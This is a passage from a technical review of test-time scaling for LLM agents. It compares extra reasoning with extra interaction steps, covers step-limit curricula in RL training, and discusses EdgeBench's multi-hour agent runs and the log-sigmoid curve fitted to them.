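The arbiter helped most when the candidates disagreed, but it sometimes overruled a correct choice when they agreed. In one failed task, nine of ten candidates chose the same action, and the arbiter picked the tenth candidate's action instead. Runs in which the arbiter never overrode a clear majority succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the others. Some of that gap may arise because harder tasks have more steps, and so more chances for an override.

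Lee and colleagues therefore called the arbiter only when the vote was close. One of their measures is the margin, the share of the leading action minus the share of the runner-up:

uncertainty = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

If five candidates split 4 to 1, the uncertainty is 1 − (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4. If they split 2, 2 and 1, it is 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the software carries out the most popular action in the first case and calls the arbiter in the second. The other measure, entropy, also depends on how widely the remaining votes are spread. In practice, 40% to 60% of steps went to the arbiter.

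The scores in the last row come from the best of several thresholds, chosen on the same tasks that produced the scores. On WebArena-Lite, the average over all thresholds was 45.6%, still above every plain vote. The selective method saves tokens only compared with other ways of using five candidates, and it still used more than four times as many tokens as a single candidate.

Shen and colleagues had only tested applying extra compute within a step uniformly. Lee and colleagues applied it selectively and gained nine points on both benchmarks, which weakens the conclusion that thinking more within a step is a poor use of compute. They did not test giving the agent more steps.

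Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, applied the same idea to the length of the reasoning. In their tests of agents with a long-term memory, an agent had 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 rounds and could reason briefly (128 tokens) or at length (1,024) before each action. Eight long allowances would use up the whole budget. To learn when a long one is worth it, the system restored the same moment of a training task twice, gave the agent a short allowance once and a long one once, and let both attempts run to the end. A small controller then learned to predict the difference. It chooses long reasoning when

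Q + λG − p_O · O − p_H · H ≥ 0

Here Q is the predicted gain in the final result, G is the predicted reduction in later work, and λ is the weight on G. G can be positive because one careful action may prevent several repairs. O and H measure how badly later steps will need the tokens, and training sets their weights, p_O and p_H.

With Google's Gemma 4 31B, this controller beat the better of two fixed strategies, always reasoning briefly and always reasoning at length, by 0.4 to 6.5 points in five of six settings. In the sixth, always reasoning at length won by 2.6 points. On the memory tests, Yan and colleagues' agent beat the best earlier method by 17 to 33 points, but it already led that method by 15 to 30 points when it always reasoned briefly. Most of the lead therefore came from parts of the agent other than the controller.

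### Revising code against its tests

Li and Shi found a much larger advantage for interaction in programming. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fifteen hard coding tasks, with a cap on tokens per task, and compared four methods. In the first, the model reasoned for longer. In the second, it wrote many separate programs, and Li and Shi used the official tests to pick one that passed. In the other two, the model wrote a program, saw which tests failed and revised it. One of these used a single agent throughout. In the other, the model alternated between a reviewer, which turned the test output into a list of faults, and a proposer, which fixed them.

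| Token cap | Longer reasoning | Best-of-N, chosen by the tests | Single agent revising | Proposer and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| 5,000 | 73.3% | 77.8% | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| 20,000 | 73.3% | 86.7% | 97.8% | 100% |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling did much better than revision because there was hardly room to revise. Revision did better from 5,000 tokens on. When revision fixed a failed program, the program had usually mishandled an edge case, such as an off-by-one boundary, and the model used the failed test to rewrite that part. Revision stopped as soon as the tests passed, so it used only about 1,000 tokens per task on average under the 20,000-token cap.

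The main weakness is that the revising agent saw the same tests that Li and Shi used to score it. Best-of-N also used these tests, but only to choose among finished programs, so the model never saw the correct outputs. Part of the gap therefore comes from showing the agent the expected answers. A programmer with a complete test suite can provide those answers, but many users can't. The commercial coding agents that Lin and colleagues tested usually passed their own checks even when they failed the official ones. Showing the agent half of the tests and scoring it on the other half would give a better estimate of what revision adds.

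The set also has only 15 tasks, and the difference between 86.7% and 100% is only two of them. Longer reasoning came closer when Li and Shi reserved more of the budget for thinking. The model then solved 13 tasks, using about 4,100 tokens per task, while the reviewing system solved 14 using about 2,600.

Further tests support the claim that revision fixes programs. On 32 new tasks, the first attempt passed 29 and revision fixed the other three. On the original tasks, revision raised Qwen3-235B from 71% to 93% and GPT-5 from 80% to 100%. These runs compared revision with a single attempt, though, so they don't show that it beats sampling at the same budget.

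Another experiment varied what the reviewer saw. When it only reread the code, the number of solved tasks rose from 10 to 13. When it also saw a linter's report, the number rose from 11 to 13, and with test failures it rose from 11 to 14. Rereading thus fixed as many programs as the tests did, which is some evidence against the view that a model can't improve on its own draft without outside information. Repair took far fewer tokens with the tests, about 2,600 per task instead of about 7,100.

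### A reviewer that makes things worse

Whether revision reduced layout defects in slides depended on the reviewer. Li and Shi had the model design dense slides from research papers, then revise them after one review. When the reviewer received exact measurements of the layout, including overlapping text and content that ran off the slide, the number of such defects fell by 73%. The other reviewer was a vision model that looked at a screenshot, and its reviews led to slides with more defects than before. It couldn't see the text beyond the slide's edge, and the changes it asked for often broke the alignment elsewhere.

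Here too, the same instrument guided the revisions and counted the defects. The system also kept the best-scoring version, which guarantees some improvement on that score. Still, the vision model's failure shows that another round of review is not enough by itself. Li and Shi have not yet tested whether people prefer the slides with fewer measured defects.

Li and Shi found no gain they could distinguish from chance in video editing or research reports. In video editing, the first attempt was already strong. In research reports, the first draft scored 0.98 for factual accuracy, which left almost nothing to correct. The model already knew most of the facts because they were well documented. Reports on obscure or recent events would better test what searching adds.

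### Agents that think instead of acting

An agent can also waste its budget by planning when it should be checking its environment. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 4,000 attempts by 19 models at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and described three patterns. Some agents kept making plans they never carried out. Some issued a chain of commands at once without waiting for the result of the first. Others gave up or declared success based on a prediction they had not checked.

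Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for these habits, without being told whether the attempt had succeeded. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Among the reasoning models, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower.

This is a correlation, and cause may run the other way, since an agent may start planning at length because its attempts keep failing. Giving up early is also close to failure by definition. The results for o1 show that these habits are different from thinking a lot. At high effort it scored slightly lower for overthinking than at low effort (2.43 against 2.77) and solved more of the bugs (29.1% against 21.0%).

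How the agent issued commands affected its success rate more than reasoning effort did. When o1 at high effort used OpenAI's structured tool-call format instead of writing commands as text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. An experiment meant to compare thinking with acting can easily measure a poor connection between the model and its tools instead.

Cuadron and colleagues also used the score to choose between attempts. Two low-effort attempts per bug cost $800 in total, and keeping the one with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3% of the bugs. A single high-effort attempt per bug cost $1,400 and solved 29.1%.

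In a more recent study, *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) could examine the reasoning itself, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows its full chain of thought. They ran the model on four agent benchmarks at four effort levels. Success rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort. The maximum level brought no measurable further gain, and 81% of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same.

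Turning reasoning off made the agent act more without improving its results. Without reasoning, it wrote about 12 times as many tokens in replies and tool calls as it did at low reasoning effort on SWE-bench Verified and a set of retail customer-service tasks. Across all the benchmarks, low effort did slightly better than no reasoning and used fewer tokens in total, evidently because a little reasoning replaced a lot of undirected action.

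Zeng and colleagues also deleted parts of the reasoning while the agent worked. At each step, a judge model marked passages that only repeated known information or padded the text, and the agent then chose its action without them.

| Reasoning deleted | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas (varied tools) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding (41% and 46%) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

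So more than two fifths of the reasoning was nearly useless for these tasks, while the rest added 16.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.3 on MCP-Atlas. A comparison at equal token counts counts both parts equally, so trimming the nearly useless part would considerably raise the measured gain per token of thinking.

### When longer interaction fails

The broadest negative result comes from *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026). Their benchmark, General AgentBench, has 496 tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and gives the agent the tools for all of them at once. To lengthen an attempt, they told the agent to continue whenever it tried to stop, until its context reached a set size. Across five models, accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell. For some models and domains, it was erratic or fell from the start.

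They checked one case more closely, Qwen3-235B on 189 search tasks. Raising the context from 64,000 tokens to 112,000 in three steps brought gains that were unlikely to be due to chance, but the further step to 128,000 did not. This doesn't show that accuracy had stopped rising, because with one run per task they could easily have missed a small gain.

Two remedies raised the scores but did not remove the plateau. In one, the agent summarised its progress before each new turn. In the other, GPT-5 reviewed the work and the agent revised it, which helped most in coding.

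Forcing an agent to continue is a harsh test of interaction, because an agent that has found the right answer can only keep it or lose it. Li and colleagues saw many tasks switch from right to wrong as the budget grew. They also ran each budget from scratch, so some of those switches were due to chance. In Li and Shi's coding tasks, by contrast, an attempt ended when the program passed a test, and no correct program was lost. Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from whether the agent has a reliable signal that it has finished.

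Separate attempts also had this problem. In General AgentBench, going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one success by about half, but the agents often failed to pick the successful attempt. GPT-5, used as an outside judge, generally did no better.

Raising the limit alone may change very little. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro under different limits on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

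| Limit on calls to each tool | Searches used on average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% |
| 10, with a running count of calls left | 8.5 | 12.8% |
| 100, with a running count of calls left | not given | 14.6% |

When the limit rose from 30 to 100 tool calls, the agent hardly used the extra calls, because it stopped when it thought it had an answer or was stuck. When each tool result included a note of how many calls remained, accuracy rose by about two points at both the lowest and the highest limit. The note came with advice on how to search under different budgets, so the count alone may not explain the whole gain.

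When agents do use a higher step limit, only a minority of tasks benefit. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) raised the limit on BrowseComp from 50 steps to 300. The median length of successful attempts hardly changed, and most of the extra steps went into attempts that still failed. The success rate rose because some hard questions needed the longer search. An average over all attempts can make the extra steps look wasteful even when those questions can't be answered without them.

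Some long attempts have no chance of succeeding. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access during software tasks, agents often kept trying to install packages they could no longer reach. Each retry looked reasonable by itself, but the agents wrote substantially more than they had with a connection.

### The comparisons side by side

Only some of these studies hold the total budget fixed, and most use models from 2025 or earlier. None compares longer thinking with more steps on a frontier model from late 2026.

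| Study | Task | Model | Budget measure | Winner | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 62 WebArena tasks | Gemma 3 12B | Tokens per attempt | Checking again | Few tasks, and a re-check also adds thought |
| *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | WebArena-Lite | A Gemini model | Thinking tokens | Longer thinking | No condition with more steps |
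| Lee and colleagues | WebArena-Lite, Online-Mind2Web | gpt-oss-120b | Total tokens per task | Arbiter on contested steps | Threshold chosen on the test tasks |
| Yan and colleagues | Memory, code, retail, mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | Shared reasoning allowance | Choosing the length at each step, narrowly | Small gaps on small test sets |
| Li and Shi | 15 coding tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | Cap on tokens per task | Revision from test failures | The agent sees the tests that score it |
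| Li and Shi | Slides | Claude Sonnet 4 | One review | Reviewer with layout measurements | The same instrument guides and scores |
| Cuadron and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 19 models | None, except dollars for o1 | Agents that check their plans by acting | Failure may cause overthinking |
| Zeng and colleagues | Four agent benchmarks | Kimi K3 | Effort level | High effort, with no gain from the maximum | Effort changes both thought and action |
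| Li and colleagues | General AgentBench | Five models | Size of context | No consistent gain from longer interaction | Agents could not stop when finished |
| Liu and colleagues | BrowseComp | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Limit on tool calls | Agent that knows its remaining budget | The note also gives search advice |

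## Training agents to use longer interactions

Training an agent under a high turn limit doesn't ensure it will use the extra turns. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared four RL methods on search agents built from Qwen3-8B. With up to 32 turns available, agents trained with two of the methods averaged about 8 searches per question, and those trained with the other two averaged only about 4. Three of the four methods produced worse agents when the training limit was higher.

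RL can't reinforce steps that an agent never takes. When an agent takes more steps, it becomes harder to determine which ones were useful.

### One reward for many actions

In the standard set-up that *Self-Credit* (2026) describes, an agent gets a single reward, after its last action. Since GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, a search that found the key document gets as much credit as one that found nothing. Researchers call the task of dividing credit properly "credit assignment".

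Long reasoning chains have this problem too, but Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRACE* that it gets much worse over tens or hundreds of tool calls. A failed attempt may consist mostly of useful actions, but the update penalises all of them for one late mistake.

To see why length matters so much, suppose, as a simplification, that one action decides the result and the others have no effect. As attempts get longer, the useful part of the update stays the same size, but the variance of the noise from the other actions grows with their number. An equally reliable update therefore needs about four times as many attempts when each takes 20 steps instead of 5. Each attempt is also four times as long, so the agent must take about 16 times as many steps in total.

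*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out another error caused by GRPO's baseline. GRPO judges late actions against the average reward from the start of the task, although the agent's chance of success may have changed since then. Suppose an agent succeeds in 25% of its attempts. In one attempt it finds the right page early, which raises its chance of success to 90%, and then a careless click lowers it to 60%. If the attempt still succeeds, the click gets the same positive advantage as finding the page.

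*GraphHCA* (2026) gives each step its own credit, based on the ratio

P(success | next state) / P(success | current state)

The ratio is 3.6 (90/25) for finding the page and 0.67 (60/90) for the careless click. These probabilities are hard to estimate without a second large model. Tao and colleagues also reward individual turns, and their search agents improved earlier in training and converged faster.

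### Copying successful attempts

Shen and colleagues, who ran the WebArena comparison of acting and thinking, trained their agents with a simpler algorithm, filtered behaviour cloning. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, the software discards the failures, and the agent trains to repeat every action in the successes. The objective to maximise is

J(θ) = E[ 1(R = 1) · Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | o₁, …, o_t, task) ]

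Here 1(R = 1) equals 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. The sum adds the log-probabilities of the actions the agent took, each given the task and the observations up to that point. Shen and colleagues chose this method because it is stable, since no update pushes down the probabilities of the actions in a failed attempt.

Training an agent on its successful attempts teaches it useless actions along with useful ones. If a task needs four actions, a successful attempt under a limit of 5 steps contains at most one useless action, but under a limit of 20 it can contain 16. Over enough attempts, the effect of these useless actions should average out, because they are about as common in successes as in failures. In a batch of a few hundred attempts, however, some useless actions will appear more often in the successes by chance, and the agent will repeat them more often in the next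 batch.

Shen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B agents with fixed limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps on the 750 WebArena tasks outside their 62-task test set. Every agent could take up to 30 steps in testing. The agent trained with the 5-step limit learned quickly, then got worse with further training and often stopped too early. A short limit yields fewer and shorter successful attempts, so this agent had much less data to learn from.

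The agent trained with 20 steps learned slowly. Early in training, it came to favour actions such as going back or trying random links, which happened to occur in successful attempts, but it recovered after several rounds. The longer limits helped on the shop's administration pages, where tasks need exploration, but made little difference on the discussion forum.

### Raising the limit in stages

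These results suggested starting with a short limit, so that the agent learns basic skills from clean examples, and raising it later. Shen and colleagues call their version TTI, for test-time interaction. They tried two schedules for the limit h in training round i:

additive: h_i = min(h_min + i − 1, h_max)

multiplicative: h_i = min(h_min · i, h_max)

With h_min = 10 and h_max = 30, the limits over ten rounds are:

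| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Multiplicative | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The agent trained with the additive schedule succeeded on 29.5% of the test tasks, and the one trained with the multiplicative schedule succeeded on 32.3%. The agent trained with a fixed limit of 20 scored nearly three percentage points lower than the multiplicative one, a difference of less than two of the 62 test tasks.

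The additive run ended with a limit of 19 steps and never reached the maximum, while the multiplicative run spent eight of its ten rounds at the maximum. The comparison therefore can't show whether the multiplicative agent did better because the limit rose quickly or because the limit was higher for most of the training.

### Results on two web benchmarks

The larger runs used tasks that Gemma had written, partly while exploring websites. Shen and colleagues collected 128,000 of these training tasks for WebVoyager and 11,000 for WebArena. A larger Gemma model judged which training attempts had succeeded. They ran the WebVoyager benchmark with 427 tasks on 13 real websites.

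This judge agreed with WebArena's own checks 88.9% of the time, but it could still let many failed attempts into the training data. Suppose the agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the judge is wrong about 11% of the successes and 11% of the failures. The judge would accept about 18 of the 20 successes and 9 of the 80 failures, so about a third of the attempts the agent learns to copy would be failures.

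| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Curriculum, 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Training with a fixed limit of 30 left the agent more than ten points worse on WebVoyager than no training. The curriculum run for that benchmark used a limit of 10 for one round, 20 for two rounds and 30 for the remaining nine. Its limits differed from the fixed-30 run's only in the first three rounds, yet its agent scored almost 20 points higher. This is good evidence that what the agent learns early affects whether it can benefit from long attempts later.

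The advantage over a fixed limit of 10 is less certain. If the results are treated as independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 9% of the time on WebVoyager and about 28% of the time on WebArena.

The average also hides large differences between websites:

| WebVoyager site | No training | Fixed 10 | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 25.7% | 25.7% | 57.1% |
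| BBC | 65.6% | 50.0% | 81.2% |
| Cambridge Dictionary | 69.6% | 66.7% | 85.2% |
| Amazon | 32.3% | 74.1% | 48.3% |
| GitHub | 54.8% | 70.9% | 45.2% |
| Coursera | 56.3% | 59.3% | 46.9% |

Each site has about 33 tasks, so one task is worth about three points, but a gap like the one on Amazon amounts to eight or nine tasks. Shen and colleagues found that on Amazon and GitHub, the curriculum agent often searched the web or consulted other sites when it could have used the site's own filters and sorting. The extra pages added distracting information.

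Longer limits had helped on WebArena's shop administration pages in the small experiment, but they did not help there at larger scale. The curriculum agent scored 15.5%, the fixed-10 agent 15.6% and the fixed-30 agent 9.7%.

### What the agents learned to do

Shen and colleagues tracked the agents' behaviour on 78 held-out WebVoyager tasks. Under the curriculum, attempts first got shorter and then longer as the limit rose. The agent also more often went back to the previous page or started a new search on Bing. Its success rate rose, while its reasoning before each action got shorter. The fixed-10 agent took fewer and fewer steps during training, while the fixed-30 agent's attempts quickly became much longer as its performance fell.

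In one task, the agent had to find an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and more than 50 reviews, and give the highest temperature in its directions. Early in training, the agent kept returning to the first recipe it had found. The fully trained agent met a pop-up it couldn't close, tried another recipe that gave no baking temperature, went back to the list and found one that met all the conditions. On a simple GitHub task, the same agent went straight to the list of trending projects, so it had not just learned to take more steps on every task.

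The agent also learned to fall back on search when an action failed. It often went back to Bing and started over, sometimes repeatedly in one attempt, although the site's own menus would have worked better. It was also weak at checking its answers. Asked for a GitHub project created in 2022, it noted that the one it had found dated from 2021 and didn't meet the criteria, then submitted it anyway. Longer reasoning before the final answer might have prevented this, but the training objective did not specifically preserve such reasoning.

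Prompting the trained agents to check again before stopping still raised their success rates. It helped most early in training, when the agents tended to stop too soon, and only modestly later.

### Other schedules and a plateau

*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with GRPO, which also learns from failures. With a limit of 10 turns in a search task, Qwen2.5-7B at first improved faster than with a limit of 5, but its performance then collapsed. The 5-turn run was stable but levelled off lower. A run that raised the limit in stages ended higher than both.

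They compared this staged training with ordinary RL on the same model in five environments. The agent could take up to 15 turns on websites, 4 in search, and 20 in the text games and simulated science experiments. They appended each new observation to the conversation.

| Environment | Ordinary RL | Staged limit |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Search questions | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 89.0% | 91.0% |
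| BabyAI (grid world) | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 50.5% | 57.0% |

The WebArena gain is two tasks out of 50, but all five differences are in the same direction. In some long attempts, the agent still clicked, hovered and scrolled unnecessarily after reaching the right page.

In the cleanest test of the step limit itself, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (*Elastic Horizon*, 2026) trained the same Qwen models with GRPO at fixed limits from 10 to 80 steps. The benchmarks were AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps such as Gmail and Spotify, and BFCL, which tests calling software functions over several turns. On AppWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model's validation score, based on the best of eight attempts, rose from about 17% with 10 steps to about 60% with 30, but was no higher with 60. On BFCL, scores leveled off at about 20 steps.

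Limits beyond the plateau use more compute without improving the agent. But the plateau's upper end is less informative, because Zhang and colleagues state that both benchmarks stop attempts at 50 steps.

They then built a controller that sets the limit from the lengths of the agent's recent successes. It takes the length that 90% of those successes stay within, adds 10 steps of headroom and moves the limit a tenth of the way there:

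K_next = 0.9 · K + 0.1 · (P90 + 10)

If the limit K is 50 and 90% of successes take 24 steps or fewer, the target is 34 and the limit falls to 48.4. If K is 15 and 90% of successes take 14 steps or fewer, the target is 24 and the limit rises to 15.9. The limit can therefore shrink as well as grow, which the earlier schedules did not allow.

| Limit in training | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
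|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 66.9% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 60.4% | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| Multiplicative, 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 55.8% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| Linear, 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 70.2% |
| Controller | 39.5% | 71.6% | 77.9% | 73.6% |

These scores average eight attempts per task, so they are lower than the best-of-eight scores in the sweep. The controller scored highest in every column, but the order of the other methods varies by column. A long fixed limit helped on AppWorld and hurt on BFCL, so the collapse Xi and colleagues saw is not a general rule.

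The comparison also lacks a run with the limit fixed at about 30, near the start of AppWorld's plateau. Such a run might have done as well as the controller. If so, the controller's advantages would be that nobody has to find the right limit in advance and that it saves tokens, up to 25% per training step according to Zhang and colleagues.

### Agents with hundreds of tool calls

Open research agents soon went far beyond 30 steps. *MiroThinker* (2025) describes models that can make up to 600 tool calls per question, whereas most earlier open models made fewer than 100. To fit these calls into a context window of 256,000 tokens, the harness keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but only the five most recent tool outputs. Even so, 600 calls leave room for an average of at most about 430 tokens of reasoning and action per call.

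*MiroThinker* first trains its models to imitate recorded attempts, then trains them on pairs of right and wrong attempts, and finally uses reinforcement learning (RL) with GRPO. After RL, the 30-billion-parameter model made much longer attempts than the version trained only by imitation, and it scored 8 to 10 points higher on average across four benchmarks. The paper presents this as evidence that interaction depth is a third dimension of scaling, alongside model size and context length.

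The evidence doesn't fully support that claim, because the comparison contains no agent with the same training but a shorter limit. RL may have taught the model to write better queries and read results more carefully, with longer attempts as a by-product. The team had also removed successful rollouts with redundant retries or more than five network failures in a row from the training data, so that the updates would not reinforce these habits. They noted that the RL version still made some calls that added little.

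*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), the team's next report, puts less weight on length. It argues that longer attempts can simply accumulate errors, and that each step has to become more reliable first. The new model trained on single steps of planning, reasoning and summarising before whole attempts. It solved complex tasks better than version 1.5 and in fewer turns. On BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard-to-find facts, it scored 74.0%, compared with 47.1% for the largest model of the first series.

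Its limit on that benchmark was 300 turns per attempt, half the earlier 600, but it could run for up to 1,800 turns in total. If an attempt ended without a valid answer, the harness discarded everything and started again, up to five times. Since a new attempt can't use what the previous ones found, this procedure is closer to repeated sampling than to one long interaction. The base model, training stages and questions also changed, so the 27-point gain can't be attributed to any single change.

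### What changes along with the horizon

Context management alone can change how much an agent gains from a long attempt. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose harness shortens the context when it gets too long, either by replacing old tool results with a summary or by dropping part or all of the history and continuing from what is left. Combining these methods gave substantial gains across a range of compute budgets. Without such a method, an agent may stop improving because its context is full, even if more observations would still help.

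Training on long texts can also help. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) trained an existing 4-billion-parameter agent for 50 RL steps on reasoning over long contexts. Its score rose by 7.0 points on BrowseComp and by 4.8 on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. The result is preliminary, but the BrowseComp gain is nearly as large as the 8 to 10 points the first MiroThinker models gained from RL with tools.

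| Work | Steps allowed | Context | Gain | Does it isolate the training limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 10 to 30 | All actions, last three observations | 5.7 and 2.3 points over a fixed limit of 10 | Yes |
| Xi and colleagues | 4 to 20, by environment | Whole conversation | 2 to 6.5 points over ordinary RL | Yes, for the schedule |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 to 80 | Whole history | Large up to 20 or 30 steps, then none | Yes |
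| *MiroThinker* | 600 | All reasoning and actions, last five tool outputs | 8 to 10 points over copying alone | No |
| *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* | 200 or 300, with up to five restarts | As above, cleared at each restart | 27 points over the first series on BrowseComp | No |

The experiments that isolate the effect of the step limit used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and at most 80 steps. Studies of agents that take hundreds of steps changed nearly everything at once, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from the higher limit.

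*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares agents before and after RL under different turn limits, with eight attempts per task. The trained agents' lead grew with the limit. Under tight limits, the untrained model did better on some tasks, even where many more tasks were still solvable within the limit. The researchers infer that RL mainly improved how the agents used long attempts and did not make every step better.

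Results differ on whether agents do better when the interaction limit is higher in testing than in training. Xi and colleagues found clear gains for all their models as they raised the number of turns at test time. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, none of the four methods gained more than 0.3 points when the test limit exceeded the training limit. Those agents mostly stopped searching long before they reached the limit, so the result is weak evidence about what they could have done with more searches.

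## Agents that interact for hours or days

The experiments that isolated the effect of a step limit in training stopped at 80 steps, but commercial agents now spend hours or days on one task. The largest study of what they gain from the extra time is *EdgeBench*, which ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, released in July 2026. It covers 134 tasks and about 38,000 hours of agent work.

### Twelve hours with a hidden judge

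The tasks come from scientific research, software engineering, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. In one, the agent has to use the detectors' data to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. ByteDance recorded an average of 57 hours of human effort per task, with a maximum of 320.

An agent can get feedback by running local tests, simulators or a proof checker as often as it likes, or by submitting its work to a judge. The judge runs hidden tests in a separate container and returns whatever the task allows, such as a score or a list of failed cases. A waiting period between submissions keeps the agent from querying the judge constantly. The harness also scores snapshots of the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the results, which lets ByteDance plot progress between submissions.

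Five models worked on every task in three separate 12-hour runs. The score is the best result so far, averaged over all tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

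After two hours, each model had already reached 70% to 76% of its 12-hour score. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between two and four hours, but only 3.2 between six and twelve. GLM-5.1 gained about 4.5 points from each of these doublings.

The measured time includes thinking, acting and waiting, so the scores show how much an agent gains from more working time, not from more steps alone. A model that generates text faster can do more work in the same number of hours.

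### A curve for performance over time

ByteDance fitted the averages with a log-sigmoid curve. It is the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to RL compute, with working time in place of compute and a starting score of zero:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max the ceiling, t_mid the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β the steepness. Here are two invented agents with a ceiling of 60 and a midpoint of one hour:

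| Hours | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 |
| 12 | 55 | 47 |
| 72 | 59 | 54 |

The agent with β = 1 has little left to gain after 12 hours. The other agent gains another seven points by running for 72 hours, six times as long.

For all five models, the curve fitted to the 134-task average had an R² of at least 0.997, meaning that it accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in the scores. The same formula also fit 28-hour runs (four models on 80 tasks) and 72-hour runs (two models on 18 tasks), with an R² of at least 0.993.

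ByteDance also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours alone and used it to forecast the rest of the 12-hour run. The typical error was below one point for every model. This is a fairly easy test, because average scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. GPT-5.4's scores deviated from the forecast, possibly because OpenAI's service was interrupted more often in the second half of its runs.

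The high R² values are also less impressive than they look. A best-so-far score can only rise, and averaging over many tasks smooths out the irregularities, so several kinds of S-curve fit the same data almost equally well:

| Curve | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line against log time | 0.717 |

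The straight line fits clearly worse, though it has two adjustable parameters and the others have three. The scores therefore follow a curve, but a difference of 0.014 points is too small to determine which S-curve is right. ByteDance acknowledges this and prefers the log-sigmoid because of a theory about how agents make progress.

### Why solved parts might help with the rest

The theory treats a task as many small parts, each worth some of the score, where solving one part helps the agent solve others. A program that runs makes debugging possible, and one proved lemma can make the next one easier. Let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached. If solved parts help unsolved ones about equally across the whole task, progress depends on how much there is of both:

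dx/du = β · x(1 − x)

where u is the logarithm of time. The product x(1 − x) is 0.09 when the agent has 10% of the score, 0.25 when it has half, and 0.09 again at 90%. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains.

To explain the logarithm, ByteDance assumes that each further level of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by a constant factor. Suppose the levels take 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. An agent that searches at a constant speed then completes them after 1, 3, 7 and 15 hours in total, so each new level roughly doubles the time spent so far. With time measured this way, the equation has the solution

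log(x / (1 − x)) = β · log(t / t_mid)

which rearranges to the fitted formula, with x = S/S_max.

The law rests on strong assumptions, and ByteDance lists several ways it could fail. If a task depends entirely on one difficult lemma, the agent's progress depends on whether it has that lemma, not on how much of the score it already has. The ceiling may not stay fixed, because a longer run might bring new parts of the task within reach. And the average over many tasks follows a single log-sigmoid only if the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds.

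A simpler explanation could account for almost the same curve. If solved parts don't help at all, but solution times across tasks follow a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, the average score follows the log-probit curve, whose error was only 0.008 points larger. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly attributed the coverage curves of repeated sampling to the mix of easy and hard problems. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that agents build on earlier progress.

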